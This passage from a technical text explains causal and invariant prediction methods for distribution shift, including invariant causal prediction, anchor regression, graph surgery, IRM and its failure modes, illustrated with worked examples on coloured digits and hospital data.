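The last row shows the problem with ordinary training. Given X₁, Y has variance 1, and X₂ measures Y with an error of variance v. The best weights are v/(1 + v) on X₁ and 1/(1 + v) on X₂, so they change whenever v does. Only the subset {X₁} has the same weight and error variance in both environments, so the method reports X₁.

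Dropping X₂ has a price. In both environments, a regression fitted there on both features has a smaller error than the causal model, whose error is always 1. The trouble starts when a model moves. The model trained in A on both features has the error 0.2 × (noise in Y) − 0.8 × (noise in X₂), with variance

0.04 + 0.64v.

In environment B, the model that uses X₂ has an error of 2.6, compared with 1 for the causal model. But the causal model has the lower error only if v exceeds 1.5, six times its value in A. Someone confident that v will stay below 1.5 should keep X₂.

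### The guarantee and its price

Peters and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α, every feature the method reports is a parent of Y:

P(reported features ⊆ pa(Y)) ≥ 1 − α.

The method reports a feature only if every accepted subset contains it. If the method accepts the true set of parents, it cannot report anything outside that set. It can therefore report a false parent only if the test wrongly rejects the true set, which happens with probability at most α. The guarantee depends only on this one test, so the method needs no correction for testing many subsets.

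The guarantee does not cover parents that the method misses, so a method that never reported anything would also satisfy it. How many parents the method finds depends on how the environments differ. Suppose v changes between A and B in the example but the variance of X₁ does not. Y then has the same variance in both, so the empty subset passes the test and the method reports nothing. If the variance of X₁ changes but v does not, the method accepts both {X₁} and {X₁, X₂} and reports X₁, their common element. {X₁, X₂} is then invariant across the training environments and predicts much better than X₁ alone, but it would fail if v changed later.

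For linear models with normally distributed noise, Peters and colleagues prove that the method can find all the parents if the environments include a separate intervention on each feature. For some graphs, a single intervention on the right parent is enough. With data from only one environment, the method returns no features, because it cannot test the empty subset without variation between environments.

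They also compared the method with six alternatives in 100 simulated settings, with 1,000 datasets for each. It kept the rate of false reports at or below the intended 5% in every setting, while each alternative reached 40% or more in some. As one would expect of a cautious procedure, it was less successful at recovering the exact set of parents. It had the highest recovery rate in 23 settings, whereas LiNGAM, a method that exploits non-normal noise, had the highest in 54.

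Computation also limits the method, because the number of subsets to test grows from 8,192 with thirteen features to over a billion with thirty. Peters and colleagues suggest first shortening the list of features by ordinary regression, which is safe only if the shorter list still contains the parents.

### The best predictor in the worst case

The causal model in the example was worse than its rival for moderate values of v. Its advantage is that nothing done to the features can make its error grow. A predictor b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ has the mean squared error

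(1 − b₁ − b₂)² × Var X₁ + (1 − b₂)² + b₂² × v.

This error grows without limit as v increases unless b₂ = 0, and as the variance of X₁ increases unless b₁ + b₂ = 1. Only the causal weights, b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0, meet both conditions, and their error is 1 however the features change.

The result holds for linear causal models in general. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, write it as

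b_causal = the b that minimises max E_F[(Y − bᵀX)²],

where the maximum is over every distribution F that an intervention on the features, but not on Y, can produce. This is a minimax result: the causal weights have the smallest worst-case error.

*Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015) extends the result to nonlinear relationships. Let S be a subset of the features for which P(Y | X_S) is invariant. The predictor E[Y | X_S] then has the lowest worst-case squared error over all distributions that share this P(Y | X_S). Replacing the features outside S with pure noise in any such distribution leaves this predictor's error unchanged, because it ignores those features. They then carry no information about Y, so no other predictor can have a lower error on the new distribution than the invariant predictor had on the original.

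That argument holds only if an adversary can turn the other features into noise. In real environments, those features may always keep some connection to Y or its causes. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) studies a narrower range of changes, in which the unstable features can respond to their own causes in any way but all other mechanisms stay fixed. In that setting, depending on the causal graph, a predictor that uses only some of the stable features can do better in the worst case than one that uses all of them.

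### Anchor regression

Few hospitals will see arbitrarily large changes in a feature. Rothenhäusler and colleagues argue that protecting against changes of any size is too conservative for most uses and reduces accuracy on data that have shifted only a little. Their method, anchor regression, protects against changes up to a chosen size.

It relies on an anchor, a variable that shifts the data but that neither the features nor the outcome can affect, such as the hospital or the year. Let r = Y − bᵀX be the prediction error for a case, and let r̂ be the part of r that a linear regression on the anchor predicts. If the anchor is the hospital, r̂ is the average error at each hospital. Anchor regression chooses the b that minimises

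E[(r − r̂)²] + γ × E[r̂²].

With γ = 1, the two terms add up to the ordinary mean squared error, and the method is least squares. A larger γ adds a penalty for weights whose predictions are consistently too high at one hospital and too low at another. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, in a linear model, this objective equals the worst mean squared error over all shifts that are in the same directions as those the anchor caused in the training data and up to √γ times as large. To choose γ, someone has to judge how much larger future shifts might be than past ones.

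One of their examples has a hidden variable H that affects both X and Y:

X = anchor + H + noise, and Y = X + 2H + noise.

The anchor is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and H and both noise terms have variance 1. The causal effect of X on Y is 1, but X also carries information about H, so least squares gives it a weight of 1.67. Anchor regression with γ = 5 gives 1.29, and as γ grows the weight approaches 1. Now replace the anchor with a constant shift. The equations imply these mean squared errors:

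| Weight on X | No shift | Shift of 1.8 | Shift of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.67 (least squares) | 3.2 | 4.7 | 14.3 |
| 1.29 (anchor regression, γ = 5) | 4.0 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| 1 (causal) | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The causal weight beats the other two only when the shift exceeds about 3.5, which is three and a half times the size of the shifts in the training data.

It also offers no protection against changes in H. If H shifts by 2 and X has no separate shift, the causal weight's error rises from 5 to 21, while the least-squares error rises from 3.2 to 10.3. Rothenhäusler and colleagues give a similar case, in which the causal weight does worse than both least squares and anchor regression for every size of shift in H. Patient frailty, which hospitals seldom record well, could be such a hidden variable.

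Anchor regression is also limited, because it responds only to changes in averages when environments are the anchor. Environments A and B in the X₁/X₂ example differ in variances, but all their averages are zero. The average error is therefore zero in both environments for any weights, and so is the penalty. If each environment supplies half the data, anchor regression gives X₁ a weight of 0.68 and X₂ a weight of 0.32 for every positive γ, the same weights as least squares. Invariant causal prediction rejects X₂ in this example because it also compares variances.

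### Removing a mechanism that will change

Sometimes a modeller knows beforehand which part of the system will differ between hospitals. In *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2018) describe a program that diagnoses lung cancer from whether the patient has chest pain and whether the patient takes aspirin. Cancer causes chest pain and aspirin relieves it, and neither effect should vary between hospitals. Smoking, which was not recorded, raises the risk of both cancer and heart disease, and doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers because of the heart risk. How readily they prescribe it is a matter of treatment policy, which differs between hospitals.

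A selection diagram represents this as a causal graph with an extra marker pointing to each variable whose mechanism may change. Here the marker points to aspirin. A predictor is called stable if it does not depend on any marked mechanism.

One way to get a stable predictor is to drop features until the relation between the remaining ones and the outcome no longer depends on the policy. Subbaswamy and colleagues call this graph pruning. In the aspirin example, it removes every feature. Taking aspirin is a sign of smoking, and the policy affects how strong a sign it is. Chest pain has the same problem because it depends partly on aspirin. The only stable prediction left is the average risk, which is the same for every patient.

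Their own method, graph surgery, keeps both features. It calculates the risk as if someone had assigned aspirin to patients by intervention, which Judea Pearl's notation for causal questions writes as do(aspirin). The intervention cuts the arrow from smoking to aspirin, and the policy drops out of the formula:

P(cancer | pain, do(aspirin)) ∝ P(cancer) × P(pain | cancer, aspirin).

In an invented example, half of the patients smoke, and 30% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have lung cancer, so 20% of all patients have it. Among patients on aspirin, 60% of those with cancer have chest pain, and so do 20% of those without cancer. For a patient on aspirin with chest pain, graph surgery gives a cancer risk of (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2), or 43%. An ordinary model instead learns the actual cancer rate among such patients at the hospital where it was trained.

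| Who gets aspirin | Actual risk, given pain and aspirin | Ordinary model from a smokers-only hospital | Graph surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers only | 56% | 56% | 43% |
| Everyone | 43% | 56% | 43% |
| Non-smokers only | 25% | 56% | 43% |

The ordinary model is accurate at the hospital where it was trained but 31 points too high at the third hospital. Graph surgery would have produced the same 43% from any of the three hospitals' data, and its largest error is 18 points. Yet the risk among patients who receive this prediction is 56% at one hospital and 25% at another. The formula is therefore stable, but it is not an invariant predictor in the sense of having the same E[Y | prediction] everywhere. It would fail a calibration check at two of the three hospitals.

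In a simulation with the same graph, Subbaswamy and colleagues trained models on ten environments and then varied the prescription policy. Least squares had the smallest error near the training environments, but its error grew quickly further away. The errors of graph pruning and graph surgery stayed stable, and surgery was more accurate than pruning because it used more information.

The graph surgery algorithm provably returns only stable predictors, finds a graph surgery predictor whenever one exists, and solves every problem that pruning can solve and some that it cannot. The minimax results, which show that graph surgery has the lowest worst-case error, cover only formulas that reduce to an ordinary conditional probability or do not depend on the unstable variables. The aspirin formula meets neither condition, so it has only the weaker guarantee that no other relationship that carries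 over without adjustment predicts better.

The method can also handle a change in the mechanism that generates Y. If the causes of cancer vary between regions, it drops P(cancer) and predicts from P(pain | cancer, aspirin) alone. The symptom is then the reliable feature and the causes are not, the reverse of the X₁/X₂ example, because which relationships hold depends on which mechanisms change.

An earlier method, Subbaswamy and Saria's *Counterfactual Normalization* (2018), added estimated counterfactual variables to the stable features. In the aspirin example, such a variable could be the pain a patient would have felt without the drug. If aspirin lowers pain by 4 points and the patient reports 3, the model would use 7. Unlike graph surgery, this method requires the causal mechanisms to be linear.

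### Transportability

Selection diagrams come from research on the broader question of when a finding from one population is valid in another. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2015) calls this transportability and defines it for causal effects, in cases where researchers have measured an effect in an experiment and want to know it for a new population that they can only observe.

Suppose a drug trial finds that the drug lowers the risk of stroke by 10 percentage points in patients under 65 and by 2 points in older ones. Half the participants are under 65, so the average effect is 6 points. In a town where a quarter of the patients are under 65, the drug should lower the risk by 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4 points. This calculation is valid if the effect in each age group is the same in both places. A selection diagram makes such assumptions explicit, because any variable without a marker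 is assumed to have the same mechanism in both populations.

Pearl and Bareinboim use the do-calculus, a set of rules for turning statements about interventions into statements about data that researchers can collect, to derive whether a causal effect can be transported to another environment. Their procedures need only a selection diagram, so researchers can find out before collecting data whether the effect can be transported and which measurements they would need. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim, 2013) gives a criterion that decides transportability for any selection diagram.

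The stroke calculation uses the age mix of the new town. Subbaswamy and colleagues want a model that works without any data from the place where it will be used, so they use only relationships that hold there without adjustment. A hospital that can describe its own patients before it deploys a model can also use relationships that need adjustment.

### What the methods assume

All the results for causal predictors require that nothing intervenes on Y or changes its mechanism. If the mechanism differs between the training environments, the true parents fail the invariance test. With enough data, every other subset typically fails too, and invariant causal prediction then identifies no causal predictors. Peters and colleagues also describe a variant that tolerates such changes in a limited number of environments, even if those environments are unknown. But no test on training data can detect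 a change that comes later, and a new treatment policy can be such a change.

The method also needs measurements of the parents. A hidden cause of Y does no harm if it is unrelated to the measured parents and its distribution stays the same. But a hidden cause that affects both Y and a measured parent can make the invariance test reject a true cause. In the anchor example, X is the only measured parent of Y, but the test would reject it because its least-squares weight is 1.67 where the anchor varies and 2 where the anchor is constant. Peters and colleagues show that, provided no effects in the graph happen to cancel out exactly, any variable the method reports in the large-data limit is still at least an indirect cause of Y.

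Weaker definitions of invariance allow for some hidden variables. Peters and colleagues propose a test that requires only that the prediction errors have the same distribution in every environment, even if they are correlated with the features. This test is much harder to compute, because ordinary regression no longer finds the right weights. *Causality-oriented robustness* (2023) compares several other definitions, including one for linear models that requires E[X(Y − bᵀX)] to be the same in every environment. The causal weights in the X₁/X₂ example pass this last test, since the average product of feature and error is 0 for X₁ and 1 for X₂ in both environments. The weights (0.2, 0.8) fail it, because the average product for X₂ is 0 in A and −3 in B.

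When the causal graph is unknown, identifying stable features depends on the choice of environments. The environments must differ enough to expose unstable features, and researchers can't define them by the outcome or by anything it affects. A researcher who wants to predict complications after surgery can split the records by year or region, but not by length of stay, because complications keep patients in hospital longer. Researchers must also assume that what holds across the observed environments will hold in future ones, because the tests cover only the observed ones. Bühlmann uses one symbol for the environments in the data and another for the much larger set in which the model has to work.

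A correct graph removes the need for varied environments, since graph surgery can work with data from a single hospital. The predictor's stability then depends on whether the modeller has drawn the graph correctly. If doctors at some hospitals also treat chest pain with a drug that the graph leaves out, P(pain | cancer, aspirin) varies between hospitals, and the predictor is unstable even though the graph implies that it is stable. Where the graph is unknown, Subbaswamy and colleagues suggest that algorithms might infer it from data, but such algorithms also need assumptions.

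## Learning invariant representations from several environments

Invariant causal prediction tests subsets of named variables, and graph surgery needs a causal graph of them, so neither helps much with a chest X-ray. A small greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixel values. None is by itself a cause or a symptom of pneumonia, because the same pixel can show lung in one patient and rib in the next. Arjovsky and colleagues assume that causal relations hold between the objects in an image rather than between its pixels. Text has the same problem, since the meaning of a word depends on the words around it. For such data, a method has to build features from the raw input as well as find the stable ones.

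### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues split the model into two parts. A representation Φ turns the image into a list of numbers, and a classifier w turns that list into a prediction. Let Rᵉ be the model's average error in environment e. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for the Φ and w that

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ), provided that w is the best classifier for Φ in every environment e.

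Suppose Φ records only whether an animal stands on grass. If 80% of the animals on grass are cows in one country and 90% in another, the best estimate of the probability that an animal on grass is a cow is 0.8 in the first country and 0.9 in the second. No single w is best in both, so this Φ violates the condition. A Φ that records the animal's shape can meet it. For the usual error measures, the condition means that E[Y | Φ(X) = h] must be the same in all environments where the value h occurs. The outcome may still be noisier in some environments than in others, which the tests in invariant causal prediction do not allow.

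This is a two-level problem and a hard one to compute. Checking the condition for a single Φ means finding the best classifier in each environment, and training changes Φ thousands of times. The practical version, IRMv1, drops the separate classifier and treats the network's output f(X) as the prediction. It adds a penalty that is large if multiplying all predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the error in some environment:

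minimise Σₑ [Rᵉ(f) + λ × (dRᵉ(w × f)/dw at w = 1)²].

With λ = 0, this is ordinary training (ERM). A larger λ allows more error in exchange for a smaller penalty. For squared error, the derivative is proportional to E[f(X) × (Y − f(X))], the average product of the prediction and its error. That average is zero if f is calibrated in the environment, but it can also be zero when f is not calibrated, which turned out to be a serious weakness of the penalty.

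### The coloured digits

To test IRMv1, Arjovsky and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, flipped a random 25% of the labels, and then coloured each image red or green. The colour matches the label in 80% of the images in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test environment. The digit gives the right label 75% of the time in all three environments, so colour predicts the label better than the digit does in training but much worse in the test.

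| Method | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the test |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

A rule that used only colour would score 85% in training and 10% in the test, and ERM's scores were close to these. IRMv1's training accuracy was about 17 points lower than ERM's, but its test accuracy was within about six points of that of a network trained without colour. IRMv1 achieved this without colour being specified as the spurious feature. The task is artificial and contains just one spurious feature.

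### Worst groups and equal errors

Other methods use the errors in the training environments directly. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa, Koh and colleagues applied to neural networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), minimises the error of the group that does worst:

minimise max over groups g of Rᵍ(f).

The method needs a group label for every training case, and its protection covers future data that are some mixture of the same groups, so the choice of groups matters. If the groups are the two training environments of the coloured digits, colour is right at least 80% of the time in both, so it still predicts the label better than the digit's shape does. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under technical conditions, minimising the worst error amounts to minimising some weighted average of the environments' errors. Colour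 predicts well in both environments, so it also predicts well in any weighted mixture of them.

Suppose instead that the groups are the four combinations of colour and label. A rule that follows colour is then always wrong in two of the groups, while a rule that follows the digit is right about 75% of the time in all four. Group DRO would drop colour, but only because someone already suspected that colour was misleading and recorded it for every image.

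Risk extrapolation requires the errors to be equal. David Krueger and a different set of co-authors from those of the paper on auto-induced shift proposed it in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020). Its simpler form adds the variance of the errors to the training objective:

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(f) + β × Varₑ(Rᵉ(f)).

The reasoning is that if a model's error rises by two points from one hospital to another, it may rise by ten at a third that differs in the same way but by more. If the error is the same at the first two hospitals, there is no trend to extrapolate.

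This assumes that a predictor based on stable features has the same error everywhere, which is false if the outcome is noisier in some places. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues with the graph X₁ → Y → X₂, X₁ and the noise in Y both have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, while the noise added to Y to produce X₂ has variance 1 in both. Predicting Y from its cause X₁ gives a squared error of 10 in the first environment and 20 in the second. Predicting Y from X₂ alone with a weight of 1 gives an error of 1 in both. No other weights on X₁ and X₂ give equal errors, so a strict version of risk extrapolation would use the spurious feature and discard the cause. Using X₁ alone satisfies IRM's condition here, because the best weight on it is 1 in both environments.

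### Calibration in every environment

Wald, Feder and colleagues, in *On Calibration and Out-of-Domain Generalization* (2021), replace the condition on the representation with one on the prediction:

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = a, environment e) = a, for every predicted risk a and every environment e.

A model that meets this is an invariant predictor. Conversely, anyone who has an invariant predictor can turn it into a calibrated one by relabelling its scores. To train for it, Wald and colleagues add a calibration penalty for each environment to the ordinary error:

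minimise Σₑ [Rᵉ(f) + λ × (calibration error of f in e)].

If a linear classifier with normally distributed features is calibrated in enough sufficiently varied environments, its weights on spurious features are provably zero. Calibration is a stricter condition than IRMv1's because it applies at each level of predicted risk, not just to one average.

### Whether the features cause the label

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues start from a definition based on interventions in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021). Let Z be something that should not affect the prediction, such as a hospital's way of marking its films, and let X(z) be the image as it would have looked with Z set to z. A predictor is counterfactually invariant if

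f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

Nobody observes the same film marked in both ways, so the definition is not directly testable. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive conditions that every such predictor must satisfy in ordinary data. The right condition depends on the direction of causation:

- If the features cause the label, and Z is linked to the label only through a hidden common cause, then f(X) must be independent of Z.
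- If the label causes the features, then f(X) must be independent of Z among cases with the same label.

The first condition applies to book reviews, because a review causes readers to vote it helpful or unhelpful. The second applies to X-rays, because pneumonia causes the shadows on the image. In the data of Zech and colleagues, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. The first condition would be harmful here because it would force the scores to have the same distribution, and so the same average risk, at both hospitals. The second requires only that patients with pneumonia have the same distribution of scores at both hospitals, and likewise for patients without it.

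Yet the second condition conflicts with calibration in every environment. If a test is positive for 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of the others at both hospitals, as the condition demands, a positive result means an 81% chance of pneumonia at Mount Sinai and a 9% chance at NIH. Unless the test makes no mistakes, no single predicted risk for a positive result can be right at both hospitals. Researchers who want an invariant X-ray model therefore have to choose whether to keep the scores of sick patients or the risk that goes with a score the same across hospitals. They do not have to choose with the coloured digits, because each label makes up half of every environment.

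Both of Veitch's conditions are also necessary but not sufficient, so a predictor can satisfy them and still change its output when Z changes. Checking them requires recorded values of Z.

### Shortcuts that pass the test

A relationship may be the same in every training environment by coincidence. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows that, in a linear model with normally distributed features, IRM can fail if there are at least as many spurious features as training environments. Each spurious feature's relationship with the outcome varies between environments, but these variations can cancel when the features are combined.

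In an invented example, half of the patients at each of two hospitals have pneumonia, and their X-rays contain two irrelevant cues. The style of the marker matches the diagnosis in 90% of images at the first hospital and 80% at the second, while the sharpness of the picture matches it in 80% and 90%. Each cue is unstable on its own, but the number of cues that point to pneumonia has the same relationship with the diagnosis at both hospitals, provided the cues are independent among patients with the same diagnosis. The risk of pneumonia is 97% with two such cues, 50% with one and 3% with none. IRM's condition does not rule out using this count, which gives the right diagnosis 85% of the time. Data from a third hospital where each cue is right 80% of the time would show that the relationship is not stable, since the risk with two cues there would be 94%.

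Arjovsky and colleagues had already proved a guarantee for linear models with d inputs and a representation of rank r, which requires more than d − r + d/r sufficiently different environments. With ten inputs and a rank of five, that means more than seven environments. They call the result pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments, though those experiments were simple.

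IRMv1 has a further weakness of its own. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduced the coloured digits to two bits, X₁ for the digit and X₂ for the colour, each +1 or −1 like the label. With the original noise levels, IRMv1's condition leads to the right predictor. They then changed the noise so that the digit matched the label 90% of the time and the colour matched it 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments. The table gives half the mean squared error, assuming unlimited data and an IRMv1 penalty of exactly zero.

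| Colour is right in | ERM | IRM, full version | IRM, practical version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of cases (training) | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 75% of cases (training) | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 10% of cases (test) | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

The method designed to remove the shortcut did worse than ordinary training. The predictions that Kamath and colleagues list for ERM imply about 0.30 in the last row, which does not change the ranking.

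The algebra is short enough to show why. If colour is right with probability q, the derivative for the predictor aX₁ + bX₂ is zero when

0.8a + b(2q − 1) = a² + b² + 1.6ab(2q − 1).

The digit-only predictor, a = 0.8 and b = 0, solves this for every q. So does a = 0.625 and b = 0.331, which relies on colour, so adding more environments of the same kind, even infinitely many, would not rule it out. This second solution exists only if the digit indicates the correct label more than about 85% of the time. In the original experiment the figure was 75%, so the problem did not appear.

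Two of the rival conditions would have ruled out the second solution. When the digit indicates +1 and the colour indicates −1, this solution gives a 65% chance of +1. The actual rate is 69% in the first training environment and 75% in the second, so the predictor is not calibrated. It is also overconfident when digit and colour agree, and the two mistakes cancel in the derivative. Its errors also differ between the environments. Among all predictors with equal errors in both, the digit-only predictor has the lowest error.

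Full IRM can also fail. Kamath and colleagues give a case with several invariant predictors, where the one with the lowest training error does not have the lowest error in other environments. They also find IRM extremely fragile to sampling, because a truly invariant predictor will look slightly variable by chance in a finite dataset.

### Representations that identify the hospital

The third kind of failure arises because IRM's condition compares environments only at values of Φ(X) that occur in more than one of them. If the representation identifies the environment, there are no such values to compare. A network that recognises the hospital, as one did in the study by Zech and colleagues, can therefore satisfy the condition by giving every image its hospital's average risk. Its predictions are then perfectly calibrated at both hospitals, even though they don't depend on the state of the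 patient's lungs.

In *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built a version of the coloured digits to provoke this problem. One class makes up 90% of the first training environment, 10% of the second and 50% of the test environment. There are three colours, and a parameter ρ sets how strongly colour predicts both the class and the environment. The problem did not show in the original coloured digits because their two training environments were so alike that a network could hardly tell them apart. Rebalancing the classes within each environment did not solve the problem.

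To fix this, they add a second penalty that pushes the representation to have the same distribution in every environment among cases with the same label. A representation that merely encodes the environment violates this condition, which Veitch and colleagues derive for labels that cause features.

| Test accuracy | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.85 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.2% | 27.8% | 24.6% |
| Second penalty alone (better version) | 30.4% | 29.5% | 25.5% |
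| IRM | 58.0% | 50.6% | 49.3% |
| IRM with second penalty (better version) | 70.2% | 63.9% | 49.3% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.1% | 73.5% | 73.6% |

The combination works well at the first two settings and adds nothing at the third, where the shortcut is strongest. Guo and colleagues justify it by noting that a representation satisfies both conditions if it predicts the label almost perfectly. But when the classes are this unequal, an imperfect representation cannot satisfy both, for the same reason as in the pneumonia test, so the two penalties work against each other.

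### When invariance is enough

These failures led researchers to look for conditions under which IRM works. Ahuja and colleagues compared it with ERM under different kinds of distribution shift. Under covariate shift, the two methods approach the same solution and need similar amounts of data, so there is no reason to prefer IRM. If spurious features are effects of the label or share a hidden cause with it, ERM stays wrong however much data it gets, while IRM comes close to the right predictor in the linear and polynomial models they studied. The number of environments IRM needs is again a limitation, since in their result it can grow as nᵖ for n features and a polynomial of degree p. Experiments on four variants of the coloured digits agreed with the theory.

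Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, dropped the restriction to particular equations. They consider all environments that share the same P(Y | X₁), where X₁ stands for the stable features, and prove that a solution of the full two-level problem has the lowest worst-case error if four conditions hold:

1. Every representation that is invariant in the training environments is invariant in all environments.
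2. The training environments together cover all values of the stable features.
3. The representation has more dimensions than the stable features.
4. The probability of the outcome varies smoothly with the stable features, without jumps. (For yes-or-no outcomes, the requirement is instead that the stable features never settle the label completely.)

An engineer can arrange the third condition, and the fourth is mild. The first rules out the cancelling cues and the hospital detector by assumption, and Toyota and Fukumizu say that nobody has yet worked out when this condition holds in their general setting. They also assume that a computer can solve the two-level problem exactly, so the theorem does not cover IRMv1.

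*Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the conditions that are necessary for a model to generalise from those that are sufficient. To generalise at all, a model must be optimal in every training environment, and its representation must keep all the information about the causal features. One way to guarantee generalisation is to train on environments that together contain every combination of causal and spurious features, including cows on sand and camels on grass. With few environments, nobody can verify the sufficient conditions. Methods that push towards them may also discard causal information, which Vuong and colleagues say is why such methods do not consistently beat ERM.

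Their argument is limited to covariate shift, because in their causal graph the spurious features add nothing to the prediction once the causal features are known. With the coloured digits, colour does add something, and the best predictor differs between the two training environments. No model can then be optimal in both, so their first requirement fails even though a useful invariant predictor exists. Their warning about lost information still applies to both cases, since a representation that discards some of the information about the disease along with the information about the hospital is of little use.

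### Environments that affect the outcome

All these methods assume that some representation has a stable relation to the outcome. Slavutsky and Blei (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, consider what to do when no such representation exists. For example, if hospitals use different criteria to diagnose pneumonia, the same lungs can get different labels, so the label depends on the hospital whichever features of the image a model uses.

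They model the difference between hospitals and then average over it. For a yes-or-no outcome, a model of this type is

log-odds of Y = 1 in environment e: s(X) + γₑ,

where s(X) is a score that a neural network computes from the image and γₑ is an adjustment for the environment, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ². Training estimates the network and σ² together. For a new hospital, whose γₑ is unknown, the predicted risk is the average over all possible values. If s(X) = 2 and σ = 1.5, for example, a hospital with γₑ = 0 has a risk of 88%, but the average over hospitals is about 81%. The prediction moves towards 50% to allow for what nobody knows about the new place.

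This changes the aim from the lowest worst-case error to the lowest average error over new environments, and it assumes that new and old environments come from the same population. The model also assumes that γₑ is independent of the features, which would fail if hospitals with sicker patients also diagnosed more readily. In simulations where the environment's effect did not have the assumed form, the method still had a lower average error than ERM, IRM and risk extrapolation, although it was no longer always close to the optimum. It also came closest to the best achievable accuracy on two versions of the coloured digits, one in which colour was spurious and one in which colour affected the label, so that discarding everything unstable would lose useful information.

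### Shortcuts in text

In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) tested whether IRM's success depends on how a shortcut arises. They used three tasks: judging whether book reviews are helpful, sorting news articles by topic, and telling thrillers from romances by their plot descriptions. In each task, they created shortcuts in three ways: inserting words that depended on the label, inserting words that shared a hidden cause with the label, and selecting texts so that an existing feature correlated with the label. In the first and third cases, the shortcut agreed with the label in 70% of one training environment, 90% of the other and none of the test data.

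IRM beat ERM on the test data in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, but scored 2.2 to 11.7 points lower than ERM on data like the training data. IRM worked even for film genres, where the label causes the text. However, the researchers had kept the classes balanced, and they note that IRM could fail if class proportions changed.

The design avoided several of the known problems. It used two environments and only one shortcut at a time. The researchers built the environments to differ in the shortcut, kept the language model fixed, and trained only a linear layer on its 768 outputs, which makes it harder to learn a representation that identifies the environment. Grunenwald and colleagues cite earlier work on natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) in which IRM helped little when the environments were ordinary genres of text, and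 more when researchers had constructed them around a known bias. The size of the penalty needed careful tuning where the shortcut carried real meaning, as when an actor's name hints at the kind of film.

### Invariance as a measurement

The quantities these methods minimise can also be used to assess a finished model, including one trained by ERM. Arjovsky and colleagues did this by plotting, for each environment, the share of cases with Y = 1 at each level of the network's output. The curves for IRM lay closer together than those for ERM, though they separated at the extremes, where there were few images.

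Three numbers can replace the graph: the derivative in IRMv1's penalty, the spread of errors between environments, and the calibration gap in each environment, which is the average distance between predicted and actual risk. The values below are for the two-bit digits of Kamath and colleagues, in which colour matches the label 80% and 75% of the time in training.

| Predictor | Derivative, two training environments | Error, two training environments | Calibration gap, two training environments | Calibration gap in the test |
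|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit only | 0 and 0 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0 and 0 points | 0 points |
| ERM | 0.001 and −0.001 | 0.15 and 0.16 | 1 and 1 points | 30 points |
| IRM, practical version | 0 and 0 | 0.15 and 0.17 | 2 and 4 points | 37 points |

ERM's values on these measures are small in training, but its predictions are off by 30 points when colour becomes misleading. The two training environments differ so little that a model's reliance on colour barely affects the measures. A small value on any of them can therefore mean either that the model is stable or that the environments are too similar to show whether it is.

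Each measure also has limits. The model that only recognises the hospital has a derivative and a calibration gap of zero, so neither reveals this flaw. Its squared error is 0.225 at Mount Sinai and 0.012 at NIH, but such a difference proves little, because a good model's squared error also tends to be smaller where the disease is rarer. The calibration gap is imprecise in small samples. Among 50 patients with a true risk of 20%, the observed rate typically differs from 20% by about six percentage points by chance, which is more than either training gap in the last row of the table.

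To calculate any of these measures, a hospital group needs predictions and recorded outcomes from several environments. It doesn't need access to the inside of the model, so it could test software it bought. It would learn most by including the hospitals that differ most in equipment, patients and disease rates, provided each has enough cases of the outcome.

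## How causal and invariant predictors perform on real data

The model trained with invariant risk minimisation (IRM) learned to ignore the colour of the digits, but Arjovsky and colleagues had added the colour themselves, so they knew it was a shortcut. In real data, the shortcuts are rarely known. Researchers who test invariance methods on real data usually compare them with ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and have found it hard to beat. ERM is also simpler and needs no record of which environment each case came from.

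### DomainBed

By 2020, researchers had published more than thirty methods for out-of-distribution generalisation, but had tested them on different datasets and chosen settings in different ways. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built a common test, DomainBed, and used it to compare ERM with eight other methods, including IRM and group DRO. Its seven image datasets include the coloured digits and PACS, which shows the same kinds of object in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Each environment served in turn as the test environment for networks trained on the others. The full comparison involved training 45,900 networks.

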